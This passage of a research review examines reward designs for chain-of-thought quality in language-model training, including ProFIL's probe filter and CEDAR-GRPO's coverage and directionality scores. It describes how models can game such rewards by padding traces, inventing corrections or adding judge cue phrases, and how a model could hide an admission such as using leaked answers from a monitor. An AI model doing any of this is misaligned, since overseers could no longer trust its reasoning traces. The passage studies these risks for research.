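Zhong and colleagues use this score only when every attempt in a group fails, the reverse of the gate in *Posterior-GRPO*. Decorating the reasoning then adds no reward to a right answer, and the model can still learn from its failures. But a wrong attempt can score well by resembling good reasoning. In their example, a wrong attempt that started from the correct facts scored 0.87 for that piece, while one that started from the wrong dates scored 0.12.

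They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark that requires steps such as counting and sorting. Three language models judged the answers.

| Version | Average accuracy on DROP |
|---|---|
| Full method | 70.7% |
| Scores for the trace and the answer simply added | 69.9% |
| No process reward | 68.4% |
| Every piece weighted equally, instead of later ones more | 68.0% |
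| Reference traces chosen at random | 66.2% |

The process reward raised accuracy by 2.3 points with the full method. With randomly chosen references, the model did worse than with no process reward. Zhong and colleagues didn't test whether the model had learned to imitate the references, so the gain in accuracy is better established than the reason for it.

### Choosing measures that are hard to fake

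Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, wanted to improve abductive reasoning, which means finding the explanation that best fits the evidence, as in diagnosis or detective work. Before choosing their rewards, they rated possible measures by how widely each applied and how easily a model could raise it through style or verbosity. Backtracking and expressions of uncertainty rated poorly, because a model can invent a mistake to correct or add "perhaps" to every sentence.

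They chose two others. *Coverage* is the share of details in the evidence that the trace explicitly connects to its explanation. *Directionality* is 1 if the reasoning goes from the evidence to the explanation, 0 if it starts from an assumed explanation and works backwards, and 0.5 if it does both. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, scores both, and the reward averages these scores with the score for a correct answer.

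The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement rather than on training with each measure. Directionality in particular looks easy to fake, because the judge's instructions list "Given these observations..." as a cue for full marks. The reward also doesn't require a correct answer, so a wrong answer with full marks for coverage and directionality earns 0.67, twice as much as a right answer with no marks for either.

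The full reward still improved accuracy. Across four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and 11 tasks they hadn't trained on, it beat a reward for correct answers alone by 2.7 points on average and was ahead on every task. Coverage and directionality worked better together than separately. For Qwen3-4B, average accuracy was 49.9 percent with the reward for correct answers alone, 50.3 with coverage added, 50.2 with directionality added and 52.1 with both.

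Salimi and colleagues also report changes in the traces of one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Coverage rose from 33.1 to 52.9 percent and directionality from 0.21 to 0.60, and the reward targeted both. Backtracking rose from 0.69 to 1.09 instances per trace and expressions of uncertainty from 0.87 to 1.37, although the reward targeted neither. Salimi and colleagues read these unrewarded increases as a sign of broader reasoning. But they had earlier rejected both measures as easy to inflate, and a language model counted the instances. They acknowledge the possible circularity and recommend human evaluation. The accuracy gains are stronger evidence, since a program checked most of the answers and a persuasive trace couldn't have affected those checks.

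### Paying nothing for padded attempts

Parekh and Goyal measure when the answer becomes available, and leave the quality of the steps alone. Their method, ProFIL, withholds reward from attempts that continue too long after the commitment point. It adds a filter to GRPO:

1. Before training, force an answer after every step of a set of traces, and label the steps after the commitment point as performative.
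2. Train a probe to predict those labels from the activations of the original model, then freeze both the probe and a copy of that model.
3. During training, run the text of each new attempt through the frozen copy and average the probe's scores over the steps.
4. If the average reaches a threshold, set the attempt's reward and advantage to zero.

The probe uses only the frozen copy's activations, so the model can evade the filter only by changing what it writes, not by changing its own activations.

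If all four attempts are correct but one is too padded, their rewards become 1, 1, 1 and 0. The three concise attempts each get an advantage of +0.58. The padded one would get −1.73, but the filter sets this to zero, so training doesn't directly discourage its text. If the padded attempt is the only correct one, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from its success.

Parekh and Goyal compared ProFIL with ordinary GRPO on four tasks, using two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The performative rate is the share of traces that the probe scores at 0.9 or higher, except in tool use, where it is the average share of planning blocks.

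| Task | Test problems | Performative rate: GRPO | ProFIL | Final accuracy: GRPO | ProFIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 500 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 131 | 0.267 | 0.076 | 21.4% | 18.3% |
| Tool use | 68 | 0.527 | 0.468 | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| MMLU-Redux | 500 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 62.4% | 62.4% |

The number of performative traces fell by a large amount only on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, where it went from 35 to 10. On MMLU-Redux it fell from eight to four, and on GSM8K the reported 100 percent reduction was a drop from three traces out of 500 to zero.

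On LiveCodeBench, Parekh and Goyal also trained a model with a length penalty. It wrote the shortest traces, but its performative rate was 0.374, higher than with ordinary GRPO. In one example, it kept deriving a solution it already had and then introduced a bug. A length penalty doesn't distinguish necessary reasoning from needless repetition. The confidence intervals for the two methods overlap, so the evidence that the penalty didn't help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

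### Did the padding really go?

A model could score well on the probe without padding its reasoning any less, so Parekh and Goyal used tests that don't depend on the probe's scores. GPT-4.1 graded 100 LiveCodeBench traces from each model and rated 49 percent of the ordinary model's traces faithful, compared with 73 percent of ProFIL's. Another judge compared pairs of traces, shown in random order, and picked the one with more padding for its length. It picked the ordinary model's trace in 71 percent of pairs on GSM8K, 72 percent on tool use, 58 percent on MMLU-Redux and 57 percent on LiveCodeBench.

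The judges' ratings broadly support the result, but the pairwise judge's ratings don't match the probe's pattern across tasks. They showed one of their biggest differences on GSM8K, where the probe had found almost no padding to remove, and their smallest on LiveCodeBench, where the probe's rate fell most. The judge and the probe are probably detecting somewhat different things. The same judge rated the length-penalised traces about as padded as the ordinary ones, at 51 percent.

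To audit the probe, Parekh and Goyal made new labels by forced answering and checked whether the probe's output still matched them. Their score is 1 if the probe ranks every performative example above every other example, and 0.5 if it ranks them at random. The probe scored 1.000 before, during and after training, so there was no sign that the model had learned to fool it. The perfect score is surprising, since the probe had scored 0.928 on held-out traces when it was first trained. A new probe, trained on the updated model, also showed a large drop in padding.

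Other results weaken the case. The size of the drop on LiveCodeBench depends on the score threshold. When every trace scoring at least 0.05 is counted, the rate fell only from 0.489 to 0.405. Parekh and Goyal also tried to reduce padding without training, by adjusting a model's activations as it wrote, and report that this couldn't match ProFIL. But the model in that test had a rate of 0.080 without any adjustment, almost the same as ProFIL's 0.076, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether training was necessary. They ran each training setup only once.

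The effect on LiveCodeBench accuracy is also uncertain. The best score during training rose from 30 to 37 percent, but picking the best of many checkpoints favours lucky ones. By the end, the ProFIL model solved 24 of the 131 problems and the ordinary one solved 28, a difference small enough to be chance. The loss could plausibly be real, because the filter discards the padded attempts, which succeed most often, on a task where successes are already rare. In the ordinary model, the third of traces with the most padding were right about 33 percent of the time, compared with about 9 percent for the third with the least.

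ProFIL measures only when an answer becomes available. A model could still pad a trace before writing anything that reveals the answer. A real check of a correct answer comes after the commitment point, so the probe may classify it as padding even if the same kind of check would catch a mistake on another problem.

### Does one kind of faithfulness bring another?

A reward for one sign of real reasoning would be more useful if it improved the others too. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using two families of measures. For the *contextual* measures, they changed the text of the trace and observed the effect on the answer. They cut the trace short, inserted a mistake, replaced the trace with meaningless symbols or paraphrased its opening. For the *parametric*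 measure, they changed the model instead, making it unlearn the knowledge behind one step, and checked whether the answer changed.

For each question, they sampled several traces and used one measure to pick the most and least faithful. They trained the model to imitate the most faithful trace, or to prefer it to the least faithful one, then scored the trained model on all the measures. They did this with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

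Training on a contextual measure improved the parametric one in 40 of 48 cases (83 percent), and training on the parametric measure improved contextual ones in 47 of 55 (85 percent). Sun and colleagues conclude that the parametric measure is the more reliable target, but these shares are nearly equal, and the second leaves out one configuration that had gone badly. The size of the gains supports their conclusion better. On one dataset, training on the meaningless-symbols test achieved about 79 percent of the parametric gain from training directly on the parametric measure, while training on the cut-short test achieved only 23 percent.

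Training on one contextual measure improved another in only 96 of 144 cases. Training on inserted mistakes worsened the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases. This makes sense, because a good paraphrase score requires the answer to stay the same when the wording changes, while the other tests reward an answer that changes when the trace does. A model trained on those tests can become more sensitive to its trace in general, including to differences that shouldn't matter.

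Sensitivity is also easy to fake, because an answer can depend heavily on a line that only states that answer. Sun and colleagues don't claim that their measures capture a model's true reasoning, and they found only small average gains. The measures were too slow to use in reinforcement learning, so the study can't show what a model would learn if it were rewarded thousands of times for scoring well on them.

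### Can such a measure survive being rewarded?

All these designs face the objection that a model will learn to exploit any measure that training rewards, and experience with step scores supports it. Liu and colleagues conclude in their survey that process reward models often help choose among finished solutions, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards can do better and exploitation can be severe. They suggest that too few step labels make the scores noisy.

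ProFIL is a partial answer. Its scorer stays fixed, so researchers can apply the same standard at the start and end of training, and compare it with judges and new labels that were not used in the reward. The threshold also limits the pressure on the model, because once an attempt passes, lowering its probe score further does not increase the reward. A reward that sums step scores, by contrast, increases with every extra step.

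However, Cui and colleagues found that a frozen process reward model became less accurate as the model it scored changed. Outside tests help only if they fail in different ways from the reward, and two language models with similar instructions may share weaknesses. Developers can also make a test unreliable by adjusting their settings until it gives the result they want.

The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust an improvement on the rewarded measure alone, but not to reject every process reward. ProFIL passed most of the separate tests, though only over short training runs with small models. Those tests checked for padding, so they wouldn't show whether the model had also stopped writing something a monitor needs. For example, the model might write "I took this from the leaked answers" after the answer is already available, and the filter could then treat that remark as padding.

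### Grading an explanation instead

Developers could avoid some of this risk by grading a separate explanation instead of the trace. The model would write its trace and answer as usual, then an explanation for the user, and the verifier would receive only the answer and the explanation. On the pens problem, the trace could contain false starts and an admission of guessing, while the explanation showed 7 × 12 = 84 and 84 − 15 = 69.

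Grading the explanation rather than the trace would reward clear working without requiring the trace to look presentable. The model could still make up the explanation afterwards to justify its answer. A user could check the arithmetic either way, but a monitor trying to find out how the model reached its answer would still need the trace. A derivation that appears in the explanation but not in the trace might be a useful warning that the model added it afterwards. A rubric for explanations would also invite the same padding as a rubric for any other response.

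Hiding the trace from the verifier wouldn't fully protect it from the verifier's influence, because ordinary GRPO would give the trace the same advantage as the explanation. Suppose that when a trace includes an admission of guessing, the explanation tends to include one too, and the verifier gives those explanations lower scores. Training would then make such admissions rarer in both.

A developer could calculate two advantages, one based on the answer and applied to the trace and answer tokens, the other based on the explanation and applied only to the explanation tokens. The explanation's reward would then put no direct pressure on the trace. But the same network writes both texts, so a habit of leaving something out of the explanation could still spread to the trace, as Redwood Research warns about rewards for answers. Using a second model to write the explanation would separate the two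 further, but the explanation would then come from a model that didn't solve the problem.
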